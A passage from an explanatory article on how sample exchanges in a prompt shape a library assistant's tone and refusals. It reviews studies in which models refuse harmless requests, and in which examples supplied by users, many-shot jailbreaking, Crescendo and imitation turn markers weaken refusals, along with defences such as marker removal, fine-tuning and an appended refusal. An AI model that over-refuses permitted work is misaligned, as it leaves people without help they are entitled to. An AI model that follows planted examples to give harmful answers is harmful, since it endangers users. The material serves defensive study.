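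A persona prompt has no labels, only answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment on chat, pairing URIAL's three questions with different answers. These are the first-turn scores out of 10:

| What the examples contained | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
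| Questions with random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The answers alone did almost as well as the complete examples, so most of the benefit came from seeing what a good answer looks like, which is evidence that format matters. But an answer in a suitable style to the wrong question removed the benefit, and an answer in an unsuitable style made performance worse. With six examples, swapping the answers around cut Llama's score to 2.13. Mismatched answers show the model how to ignore the question, whereas random labels in a classification task may be fairly harmless.

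These were base models, and a trained assistant may be better at overlooking a bad example, but the library shouldn't count on that. It should take its example questions from real enquiries and have a librarian write answers that the desk would be happy to send, not placeholders that only have the right tone. Examples in the right format still don't guarantee that the assistant will make the right decision about whether to help, since models can learn format and compliance separately.

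### System prompt or earlier turns

*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* reports the most thorough test of placement. Cobbina and Zhou tested the same five examples in four positions, using ten open models and eight tasks. Models usually performed best with the examples at the start of the system prompt. Placing the examples after the user's question changed more than 30 per cent of predictions on question-answering tasks without making them more accurate. On a news summarising task, 49 per cent of the summaries by the small model Llama-3-3B improved with the examples at the start, compared with 1 per cent with them at the end.

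The pattern had exceptions. Llama-3-70B did far better on arithmetic with the examples at the end, and larger models were generally less sensitive to where the examples were placed. Cobbina and Zhou measured success at tasks, not tone, and none of the four positions they tested put the examples in invented earlier turns. For tone, the choice between placing examples in the system prompt and in earlier turns rests mostly on vendors' habits and on anecdotes like the Haskell blogger's.

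The system prompt is the sensible place to put the exchanges first, because tags can mark them as examples there. If the replies are still too long or too formal, the library can try presenting the same exchanges as earlier turns in the conversation.

The developer should also check where the examples appear in the prompt. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces has a separate field for instructions. OpenAI says that from GPT-6.2 onward, the software adds the contents of that field after the conversation. A developer who keeps examples there may therefore move them from the start of the prompt to the end just by switching to the new model. OpenAI recommends putting reusable instructions in a developer message at the very beginning, which also makes them eligible for cheaper processing.

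### When the model copies too much

Examples show the model all of their features, including ones the developer never thought about. Length is the easiest to see. In Lin and colleagues' test, plain examples cut Llama-2-7B's answers from 162 words to 87, although the prompt's developers had not asked for shorter ones. The average score still rose, so anyone who checked only the score would have missed the change. The library wants short answers about renewals, but a reader who asks how to start researching a family history needs more than two sentences.

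Stock phrases can spread in the same way. URIAL's example answers all begin by welcoming the question, and nothing in them indicates whether the greeting is part of the persona or a habit of the person who wrote them. The rest of the prompt can also affect layout. Anthropic notes that removing markdown, the symbols used for headings and bold text, from a prompt can reduce markdown in the replies. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic warned that these models attend to details in examples, so the details need to match the behaviour the developer wants.

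Showing the model a bad answer as a warning is risky for the same reason. Google illustrates this with a prompt that tells the model not to end haikus with a question, then shows a haiku that does. It recommends showing a haiku that ends with an assertion instead. Similarly, a library that wants to avoid gushing replies should leave examples of them out of the prompt.

To find unwanted copying, the developer can write a second set of examples with the same tone but different subjects, openings and closing lines. The developer then asks the model the same questions with no examples, with the first set and with the second, and compares the length of the replies, their first and last sentences, and any run of about six words that also appears in the prompt. If "Happy to help with that!" appears only with the set that contains it, the model has copied it. If both sets halve the length of every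 answer, the cause is probably something they share. The test questions should include some that need a long answer and some unrelated to books.

When a model copies an unintended feature of the examples, the usual remedy is to vary that feature or add a rule, such as "two sentences for simple questions, and as many as you need for others". It is worth checking for unintended copying again when the model changes, because examples that make one model pleasantly brief could make another curt. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is more concise by default than GPT-5.5 and that old requests for brevity can make its answers too short. Claude Opus 5 gives longer replies than earlier Opus models, and Anthropic recommends a short instruction to keep them concise.

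### Does the persona go deeper than style?

In 2024, Choi and Li proposed persona in-context learning (PICLe), a method for choosing persona examples. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on statements typical of the target persona, then picked the examples to which the copy assigned a much higher probability than the original model did. This selects examples by the evidence ratio from the previous section, and Choi and Li reported that it worked better than the other selection methods they tried. They tested whether the model agreed with statements the persona would endorse, which, like the Yes-or-No questions behind the formula, measures self-description rather than behaviour.

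Berczi and colleagues scored persona and behaviour separately. The persona score measures how firmly the model speaks as the persona, including when a user asks it to step out of character and say what it really is. The behaviour score measures how far the model's behaviour shifts towards harm, mainly through refusals and tests of values. Personas set by examples were typically easy to break, and the model went back to being an AI assistant when pressed. On GPT-4.1, the examples barely changed the behaviour score for either Voldemort or Stalin.

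With other methods, too, a model could adopt a convincing voice without changing its values. Given a short seed prompt, GPT-4o spoke as a mystical persona called Spiral and scored 0.81 out of 1 for adopting the identity, but it still refused all 40 harmful requests. Berczi and colleagues found no combination among those they tested in which the model's behaviour changed a lot while it kept its usual identity.

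The results are only a rough guide for the library, partly because the examples were biographical. The behaviour score also counts only movement towards harm, so a persona that made a model more careful would score close to zero, as Marie Curie did. Most of the scores come from eight samples per question, and question wording mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one, a measure of how often Voldemort explained away facts he shouldn't know fell from 0.94 to 0.55.

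A few examples are unlikely to give a well-trained assistant a new set of values, which is helpful to a developer who only wants to change the tone. It is less helpful to a library that also wants the assistant to refer medical questions to a pharmacist. The exchange about the cold remedy can show how a referral should sound, but the prompt should also state the rule explicitly.

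## Choosing examples to set what the assistant refuses

Suppose the library's developer drafts two prompts. In the first, every sample exchange is friendly and the assistant always answers, whether it is renewing a book, listing detective novels or giving directions to the local history room. The second adds a few exchanges in which the assistant declines, such as the one about the cold remedy. Then one reader asks which books a neighbour has borrowed, which the assistant should refuse to answer, and another asks for a history of the opium trade, which it should find. Neither draft mentions borrowing records or drugs.

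The first draft might make the assistant too willing to comply, because its examples show the assistant agreeing to every request. It might also make the assistant more careful, if the friendly exchanges suggest a well-behaved character who would refuse when it should. Askell and colleagues' results favour the second possibility, since their polite sample conversations made base models less harmful without including any refusals. URIAL's higher safety scores are weaker evidence, because its prompt also showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. But a trained assistant already refuses some requests, and friendly examples could conceivably make it refuse fewer.

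### Friendly examples and harmful requests

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this on four open chat models. They filled each prompt with invented earlier turns in which the assistant answered every request, including harmless ones taken from a collection of ordinary chats and harmful ones. The user's real message was always a harmful request, from a pool of 1,404 that they assembled from three standard safety tests, so a high compliance rate is bad. They ran each request twice with different examples, and a classifier decided whether the reply was a refusal. With no examples, the compliance rate was 33.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 22.4 for Gemma-4-31B, 15.7 for OLMo-3.1-32B and 10.3 for GPT-OSS-20B.

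They compared three hypotheses about what the model learns from the examples. Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns only that this assistant complies, so an answered question about pasta affects the model's compliance as much as an answered request for something dangerous. This gives P = f(*N*_b + *N*_h), where P is the probability that the model complies with the final request, *N*_b is the number of harmless examples, and *N*_h is the number of harmful ones.

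Under the harmful-count hypothesis, P = f(*N*_h). The model answers harmless questions anyway, so a friendly answer to one is equally likely under the target persona and the default. Adding more such examples therefore doesn't change the log odds.

Under the joint-count hypothesis, compliance with harmful requests can depend separately on the number of harmless examples, *N*_b, and the number of harmful ones, *N*_h: P = f(*N*_b, *N*_h). Adding harmless examples might then raise compliance, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution.

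To test the total-count hypothesis, that compliance depends only on how many examples the prompt contains, researchers fixed the total at values between 4 and 128 and varied the harmful share from none to all. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. In GPT-OSS, compliance barely changed, and the differences were significant at some totals, but not when the harmless examples were close rewrites of the harmful ones. The hypothesis therefore clearly fails for the first three models but is harder to judge for GPT-OSS, which hardly responded to examples of any kind.

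Dai and Patel then held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted a regression:

log[P/(1−P)] = β₀ + β₁ log(*N*_h + 1) + β₂ log(*N*_b + 1).

The left side is the log odds of complying. The logarithms on the right give each extra example less weight than the one before, much as Bigelow and colleagues' formula does. The key coefficient is β₂, which is zero if harmless examples don't matter, positive for amplification and negative for dilution. With natural logarithms, going from 0 to 32 harmless examples multiplies the odds by 33^β₂, as shown in the last column of this table.

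| Model | β₂ | Odds of complying after 32 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 times as high |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 times as high |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 times as high |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 times as high |

This would lower a compliance rate of 50 per cent to about 33 per cent for Gemma, and raise a rate of 10 per cent to about 11 per cent for GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS result is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but the regression uses about 42,000 answers, and even a trivial difference can be significant in a sample that large.

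Dai and Patel suggest that Llama and Gemma infer a "helpful and harmless" assistant from the friendly exchanges, even though almost none of them concerned safety. That fits the inference account, but the harmless examples could also just dilute the harmful ones by making the conversation look more ordinary.

Dai and Patel repeated the first test with harmless examples that sound dangerous, from a collection called OR-Bench, and found the same trends as with ordinary chat. For the detective novels, this suggests that showing the assistant answering a harmless question about poison probably doesn't teach it to answer harmful ones.

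The regression has a serious limitation for anyone writing a normal prompt, because every prompt in it contained at least eight harmful requests that the assistant had answered, and no library would write those. One result from Llama is somewhat reassuring. With 48 harmless and 16 harmful examples, it complied with harmful requests 10.5 points *less* often than with no examples, so the harmless examples more than offset the harmful ones. But this result comes from one small model given 64 examples, and the library's prompt has only three.

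### The spillover in OLMo and when it stopped

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from different points in its training, so Dai and Patel could check when harmless examples stopped affecting its compliance with harmful requests. The first version had only been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Its β₂ was +0.092, which by the same arithmetic means that 32 harmless examples would raise the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 38 per cent.

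The next version had also gone through preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Its β₂ was −0.011, not distinguishable from zero. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but did not change β₂.

The paper's abstract describes preference optimisation as the critical stage, but the body reports only that the change coincides with it. Results from one family of models can't support a stronger claim. They are still a useful warning for a developer who fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand sample answers without preference optimisation. Friendly examples may weaken that model's refusals even if they wouldn't weaken those of a finished commercial assistant.

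### Order and stock phrases

Dai and Patel also varied the order of 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, right before the real request, and intermediate when the two kinds were alternated or shuffled. It was lowest, at nearly identical rates, when the harmful ones came first or in the middle, so compliance seems to depend on whether any harmful examples are close to the request. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. GPT-OSS's compliance again hardly changed.

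When only 16 of the 64 examples were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1 per cent of requests if the harmful examples came last and 22 to 32 per cent otherwise. With no examples, it complied with 22 per cent. But when 48 were harmful, alternating them with the others produced slightly more compliance than putting them last (72.5 against 68.3 per cent), so putting them last doesn't always have the largest effect. Nobody has shown that sample refusals follow the same pattern. If they do, a developer who happens to end the list with a refusal will get a more reluctant assistant than one who ends it with the book renewal.

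The same paper has the best evidence that a model can pick up a style of speaking from examples without learning what to refuse. Dai and Patel began every sample answer with a fixed phrase, either "Answer:" or "Sure I can help with that!", and counted how often it appeared in the model's replies. Llama put "Answer:" at the start of 86.9 per cent of its refusals. It even began about half of its refusals with "Sure I can help with that!" when the examples used that phrase. Gemma almost never used the second phrase when refusing (0.1 per cent), but used it in 52.1 per cent of its compliant answers.

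Llama, then, seems to handle style and refusal separately, while Gemma seems to drop the style taught by the examples when it refuses. A library using a model like Gemma could get the right tone in every ordinary reply but the model's stock wording in referrals.

Stock phrases can also affect whether the assistant refuses. Starting the sample answers with "Sure I can help with that!" raised compliance with harmful requests by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, and lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel guess that the phrase may make Gemma suspicious. An opening that a developer adds for warmth can therefore make refusals more or less common, at least in prompts that also contain harmful examples.

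### Do examples suit some system prompts better than others?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* that examples help when the system prompt describes a role and do harm when it describes a task. If this held up, it would settle much of the library's problem. Their role prompt begins "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", and their task prompt begins "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses". They added to each prompt either three harmless questions with answers, such as one about the capital of France, or three refusals of harmful requests.

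They then sent harmful requests wrapped in six well-known jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals, and used a classifier to measure the share of safe replies. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, they report that examples raised the safe rate by 2.0 to 2.2 points on average with the role prompt and lowered it by 6.6 to 8.7 points with the task prompt.

These averages don't cover the same models. The paper gives results for five, one of which is Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. Recalculating from the paper's own figures gives this:

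| System prompt and examples | Reported | Four models without reasoning | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role, harmless examples | +2.0 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Role, sample refusals | +2.2 | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| Task, harmless examples | −6.6 | −7.0 | −6.6 |
| Task, sample refusals | −8.7 | −6.9 | −8.7 |

The reported gain of +2.0 from adding examples to a role prompt matches only the three models whose safe rate went up. It leaves out one other model and the reasoning model, although the reported losses for the task prompt include the reasoning model. Across all five models, adding examples to a role prompt produces no gain.

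It also disappears in the paper's broader results. Averaged over all four sets of test requests, harmless examples lowered the role prompt's safe rate by 0.6 points (standard deviation 3.1), and sample refusals lowered it by 0.9 (standard deviation 5.4). With the task prompt, the drops were 3.0 points (standard deviation 7.6) and 4.0 points (standard deviation 5.4). These drops are larger, but the effect varies a lot between models. Qwen-7B-Chat lost 21.2 points on AdvBench when harmless examples were added to the task prompt. Without that model, the average loss from harmless examples is about 3 points.

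Leaving out the reasoning model also matters because many current assistants reason before they answer, so it is arguably the model in the set most like what a library would buy. Three sample refusals made it refuse less reliably, cutting its safe rate by 13.2 points with the role prompt and by 15.9 with the task prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning gives the attack another chance to succeed, but they don't test this explanation.

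Their explanation of the main result is also shaky. They argue that examples strengthen a role, as the inference account describes, but weaken a task instruction by drawing the model's attention away from it. If *L*₀ is the length of the instruction and *L*_F the length of the examples, the instruction's share of attention should fall roughly as *L*₀/(*L*₀ + *L*_F). But the role prompt is about as long and stands in the same place, so its share should fall just as much. And Qwen3-8B without reasoning became 4.7 points safer when harmless examples were added to the task prompt. Every prompt with examples had exactly three, so the experiment can't show whether the effect grows with length.

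The comparison used only one role prompt and one task prompt. Both include an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so the role prompt is partly a task prompt, and the two differ mostly in phrasing. A second wording of each might have given a different ranking. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that false refusals varied considerably with how strictly the prompt required an answer.

Wang and colleagues measured Qwen-7B-Chat at 79.0 per cent safe with no system prompt, 96.5 per cent with the task prompt and 75.3 per cent with the task prompt plus three harmless examples. A few simple questions, like asking for the capital of France, were enough to cancel the written rule's entire gain. The model is old and small, and the wrapped requests were deliberate attacks. But a developer who finds that a rule works and then adds friendly examples for tone should test the rule again.

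### What sample refusals do to harmless requests

An assistant may also refuse harmless requests, such as one for a history of the opium trade. XSTest, a common test for this over-refusal, contains 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful requests for contrast. Wang and colleagues also used it, but only with the jailbreaks, and they don't report refusals separately for each type of example.

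Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, did make the comparison that the library needs. Among 11 ways of protecting a model, they tested a prompt containing sample safe responses. These are the results on XSTest, in per cent, without and with the samples:

| Model | Harmless requests fully refused | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.8 → 11.7 | 18.1 → 13.0 |
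| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.8 → 3.6 | 31.5 → 26.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.4 → 7.2 | 11.1 → 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.4 → 2.4 | 28.0 → 35.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 8.0 → 6.4 | 15.0 → 15.6 |

DeepSeek and Phi refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, as one would expect. Mistral got worse on both, refusing more harmless requests and accepting more harmful ones. Some of the other changes amount to only two or three requests and could easily be noise. Still, it is hard to conclude from this table that sample refusals reliably move the refusal boundary to where the developer wants it.

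As a side effect, the samples cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice health questions from 53 to 36 per cent, while Mistral's and Qwen's stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop. A library that expects questions about health books therefore has reason to check whether the assistant's answers are still correct, as well as whether it gives them.

These models are all fairly old. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tried to make refusals kinder in a newer one, Qwen 3.5 27B. The system prompt contained instructions to acknowledge the person, decline gently, suggest a step they could take and point them to a helpline, along with two sample exchanges for each of five sensitive subjects. The share of refusals that pointed the user to outside help rose from 65 to 95 per cent. The library wants much the same effect from its pharmacist referral.

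On XSTest, however, the model fully or partly refused 24.0 per cent of harmless requests, up from 13.2 per cent with no system prompt, even though the prompt explicitly told it to answer educational questions about these subjects. Refusals of harmful requests also rose, from 59.0 to 78.5 per cent. Barmina and colleagues didn't test the instructions and the examples separately, so either could be responsible.

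Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a model trained on harmful requests paired with refusals also learns to associate refusing with the harmless words and phrases in those requests, which they call refusal triggers. Something similar could happen within a prompt, which is one way the library's referral could spread to the reader who only wants a cookbook for diabetics.

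This parallel is only plausible, and even in training the effect isn't universal. When Barmina and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on about 7,000 of their supportive refusals, it refused fewer harmless XSTest requests than before (3.6 per cent), but also far fewer harmful ones (17.0 per cent). It had learned to refuse requests on five subjects but had become less strict on others.

### One earlier exchange in a commercial assistant

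Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, many of them small. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models in August 2026 and found that a single earlier exchange could greatly affect whether a model refused. The requests asked for a negative opinion about real institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Models sometimes answer such requests and sometimes decline.

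In one version of the experiment, the user first asked a neutral question on the same topic and the model answered it. This made all nine models less likely to answer the test request, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer rate fell from 24.7 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

In another version, the model first refused an extreme request on an unrelated topic. Afterwards, the two Claude models moved in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 answered the test request more often (up from 27.2 to 44.0 per cent), while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped answering it (down from 30.8 to 0.3 per cent). GPT-5.6 sol also answered less often (down from 59.2 to 35.3 per cent).

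The effect also depended on the type of request. Jordan repeated the experiment with requests that the models had sometimes refused in public tests, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or a script. With these requests, a harmless first question had no clear effect, but an unrelated refusal lowered compliance in every model that had at least 20 such requests, including Opus 5.

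These earlier exchanges were real, but they seem comparable to example turns invented by a developer, since the format is the same. The comparison suggests that a single sample refusal can change borderline answers, and that the direction of the change is hard to predict without testing the example on the model in question.

### Writing and checking the examples

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the system prompt usually made more difference than the examples did, which is another reason to state the rule in words. The role prompt alone raised Qwen3-8B from 75.6 to 98.8 per cent safe, and adding examples then changed that by less than two points either way. The library's prompt should therefore say that the assistant never discloses what other people have borrowed, whether or not an example shows it.

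Examples are better suited to showing where a rule stops applying. The developer can write them in pairs on the same subject, with the assistant answering one request and declining the other. In one, a reader asks for a book on how sleeping pills work, and the assistant finds two. In the other, a reader asks how many are safe to take, and the assistant refers them to a pharmacist. The pair makes the model less likely to treat the words "sleeping pills" as the reason to refuse.

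No experiment here has tested pairs like this in an assistant's prompt, but two of Jordan's results give the idea some support. In the first, GPT-5.6 sol had to write new requests that Opus 5 would sometimes refuse. It produced usable ones 10 per cent of the time from a written specification, and 70 per cent of the time when the specification was replaced with lists of requests that Opus 5 had declined and had answered. When the new requests had to cover a wider range of subjects, the lists worked only 23 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for the specification. Recognising a boundary is also a different task from respecting it. In the second, Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and 263 were no longer refused. What a request asks for can matter more than its topic, so the requests in each pair should differ in what they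 ask for.

It also makes sense to vary how the sample answers begin, given how one cheerful opening affected Llama and Gemma. The list is also worth testing twice, first with an answered request at the end and then with a declined one.

Then the developer has to measure the result, ideally with three prompts: the rule alone, the rule with friendly examples, and the rule with pairs. Ordinary enquiries are not enough to reveal over-refusal. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two protective prompts led to refusals of fewer than 1 per cent of routine science, maths and coding questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by about 8 and 16 points.

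XSTest is now too easy for many commercial models. In Jordan's screening, they refused only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of its requests, compared with 15 to 45 per cent on a newer set, FalseReject. The library would do better still to test the assistant on about fifty awkward but innocent requests collected from its own desk staff, along with a similar number that the assistant should decline. Asking the model what it would refuse is no substitute for testing it. When Jordan had Opus 5 write questions that it would find hard to answer, it refused fewer than a quarter of them in any of four tries.

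If the pairs lead to more correct referrals and the assistant still provides the opium history, they are worth keeping. If they mostly add refusals of innocent requests, the developer should remove the examples of refusals, keep the written rule and run the same requests again.

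## Guarding against examples supplied by other people

The prompt also contains text that the library's developer didn't write. Readers type questions and paste in documents, and the assistant may look up catalogue records or web pages. The model receives all of this in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's examples, and any of it can affect the reply.

Suppose a reader pastes in a forum thread in which forty people ask about their tablets and strangers confidently tell them how many to take, then asks the assistant about sleeping pills. The library's prompt contains one exchange that ends with a referral to a pharmacist, while the thread contains forty that end with a dose. The thread makes a referral less likely, whether the model infers a character from the examples or copies them. This reader means no harm, but someone who wants the assistant to misbehave can supply such examples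 on purpose.

A model that ignored examples would be safe from those supplied by other people, but the developer couldn't use examples to set its persona. A defence therefore has to make the model treat examples differently depending on who supplied them or what they show.

### Who writes which part of the prompt

The markers around each message show whose it is, so a company can train its models to give some messages priority over others. OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. OpenAI (2025) sets it out in the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour:

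| Text | Who writes it | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Root rules | OpenAI | Highest; no message can override them |
| System messages | OpenAI | Below root rules |
| Developer messages | The library | Below system messages |
| User messages | The reader | Below developer messages |
| Default guidelines | OpenAI | Below user messages |
| Earlier assistant turns | The model, or a developer who invents them | None |
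| Tool results and quoted text | Anyone | None by default |

The library's system prompt counts as a developer message in this ranking because OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages. The ranking comes from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI revised the spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no changes to authority levels.

Under this ranking, the library's own examples may have no authority. Invented assistant turns have none, because they have the same role as the model's real replies. Exchanges in the system prompt may have none either if the developer wraps them in XML tags, as Anthropic recommends for Claude, because OpenAI counts XML as quoted text. The model should treat any instructions in quoted text as information, not as orders. The examples can still affect its tone, but on a strict reading, a referral that appears only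 in an example doesn't override a reader's request for a dose.

The remedy is to add a plain sentence outside the tags. In one of OpenAI's illustrations, a shop's developer message tells the assistant to adapt its style to a customer's quoted preferences but to ignore anything in them that would affect the substance of its behaviour. The assistant should add the thank-you message the customer wanted but refuse to ship the order free. The library could write that the assistant must handle medical questions as the examples show, and that pasted text never changes how it does so.

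These rules describe what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect them. They are also easier to apply to instructions than to examples, because a forum thread contains no order for the model to disregard and only makes one kind of answer more likely. The Model Spec does tell the assistant not to let lower-ranked content, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets higher-ranked principles. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can do this after reading forty examples. A library that buys its model from a company other than OpenAI needs to check that company's rules.

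### The many-shot result of 2024

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, gave the most widely used commercial models of the time up to hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly. The effect followed a power law. If *L* is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely, then after *n* examples

*L* = *Cn*^(−*s*), or log *L* = log *C* − *s* log *n*.

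On a graph of log *L* against log *n*, this relationship is a straight line. The intercept, log *C*, is the model's resistance after one example, and the slope, −*s*, shows how quickly that resistance falls as examples accumulate. Training at the time raised the intercept, which made harmful answers less likely at first, but it left the slope unchanged, so an attacker could still succeed by using more examples.

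To see why the slope matters, suppose a harmful answer becomes likely once *L* falls to some threshold *L*\*. The number of examples needed is

*n*\* = (*C*/*L*\*)^(1/*s*).

If *s* = 0.25 and an attack needs 100 examples, raising *C* by half multiplies that number by 1.5⁴, or about five, to roughly 500. Halving *s* instead squares the number, to 10,000. If *s* falls to zero, adding examples no longer helps the attacker. These values are invented, but they show why later researchers tried to flatten the slope. The attack was also often more effective on larger models, which is a reason to be cautious about defences tested on small ones.

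### Training the model and removing false markers

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did flatten the slope by combining a change to the input with extra training, though only on Llama-3.1-8B.

For the input change, whoever hosts the model removes any turn markers from the user's message so that a pasted conversation no longer looks like real history. An attacker can use imitation markers instead, so the researchers tested the defence against those.

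The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained a long run of examples in which an assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user, followed by a final reply that broke the pattern with a refusal or a polite answer. Others were ordinary chats. The researchers also included a few number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples, so that it would keep that ability.

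They then gave the model new requests after 48 bad examples, or 28 for the third set in the table. These are the percentages of replies that one of the two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated as appropriate:

| What the bad examples showed | Original model | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, set 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful answers, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
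| Harmful answers, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Removing the markers almost eliminated the harmful answers but not the insults. The insults also appeared after fewer examples. After four examples, 58 per cent of the original model's replies were appropriate in the insult test, compared with 94 to 97 per cent in the other three tests. At least in this model, other people's examples changed the tone more easily than they changed which requests it refused.

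After fine-tuning, adding examples no longer made the bad answer more likely in three of the four sets, but it still did in set 1, though more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would start giving the bad answer on that set after about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens. That is four times the longest prompt they could test, but many current models accept far longer ones.

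They think their fine-tuning succeeded where the 2024 training failed because their training conversations included imitation markers. They also suspect that removing the real markers worked so well partly because a small model struggles to interpret unfamiliar ones. A larger model might work out what the imitations mean, and so benefit less from the removal.

In the one test that directly measured ordinary in-context learning, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the original. Each prompt contained up to 64 rows of ones and zeros, each followed by a matching row of "odd" and "even", and the model had to continue the pattern for a new row. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its MT-Bench score hardly changed (7.73, compared with 7.85).

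Its style did change, however. In long, friendly conversations, Claude chose the original model's reply 52 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 23 per cent, apparently because the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. The gap was similar on a second set of conversations, and GPT-4, the other judge, also favoured the original model. The researchers expect more varied training conversations to reduce the problem. We also can't tell from the number test whether three exchanges would still set a persona. If a comedy site used rude examples to get a rude assistant, the model might have learned to disregard them.

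Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering, using directions meant to help the model distinguish the user's text from its own. Every version either was too weak to stop the attack or also disrupted the model's normal use of the prompt. This is some evidence that the helpful and harmful effects of examples are hard to separate inside a model.

### One refusal at the end

A developer who rents a model usually can't retrain it this way, but can add text to the prompt. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SafeEnd, which adds the same example of a harmful request and a refusal to every prompt. The example goes after the user's question, right before the model replies.

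The idea came from looking at the internal states of two small models as they read the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bad examples. With each increase, the state moved further from the region typical of harmful requests and closer to the one typical of harmless requests. The researchers interpret this as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, in which reading the examples shifts the model's state much as training on them would. A sample refusal should then push it back:

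ΔZ(*x*) ≈ ΔZ_harm(*x*) + ΔZ_safe(*x*).

Here ΔZ(*x*) is the total shift in the model's state at the question *x*, and the terms on the right are the shifts caused by the bad examples and the refusal. The researchers argue that one refusal can outweigh dozens of bad examples because safety training has taught the model to answer many different harmful requests in much the same way. A refusal therefore causes a strong shift in one direction, whereas the bad examples cause weak shifts in many different directions.

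They tested SafeEnd against 32 bad examples and against Crescendo, an attack that moves towards a harmful request over several turns. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, without and with SafeEnd:

| Model | Bad examples | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 4.2 | 77.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 → 3.5 | 48.8 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 → 4.5 | 46.0 → 0.0 |
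| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 → 4.2 | 57.0 → 0.0 |

The refusal's position made a large difference. On Llama, putting it at the start of the prompt only lowered the success rate of the bad examples from 63.5 to 58.0 per cent, while putting it in the middle lowered the rate to 42.5. The formula has no term for position, so it can't explain this. A recency effect, in which text closer to the question has more influence, fits better. It would also fit Dai and Patel's finding that harmful examples usually do the most damage when they come last.

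This is a problem for the library's exchange about the cold remedy, which comes at the start of the prompt, before anything a reader pastes in. The exchange may work well for ordinary questions but do little against forty later examples.

The results look almost too good. Across two sets of requests, SafeEnd reduced the success rate of Crescendo and another multi-turn attack to exactly zero on all four models. The paper also gives the success rate against Qwen without a defence as 39.5 per cent after 32 examples in one place and after 256 in another. The automatic judge checked only for harmful content, so an irrelevant answer would count as safe. Another group needs to repeat the experiment before developers rely on these figures.

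The reported side effects are small. On XSTest, refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent for Llama and from 19.3 to 19.7 per cent for Qwen. Scores for maths, general knowledge and long documents fell by less than one point, and the extra text added about 0.05 seconds to Llama's response time. None of these tests measures whether the model still learns a tone from the developer's examples when the last example it reads is a refusal. A library that tries the method could write the refusal in the enquiry desk's voice, then check that ordinary replies haven't become colder.

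### Refusals chosen to match the question

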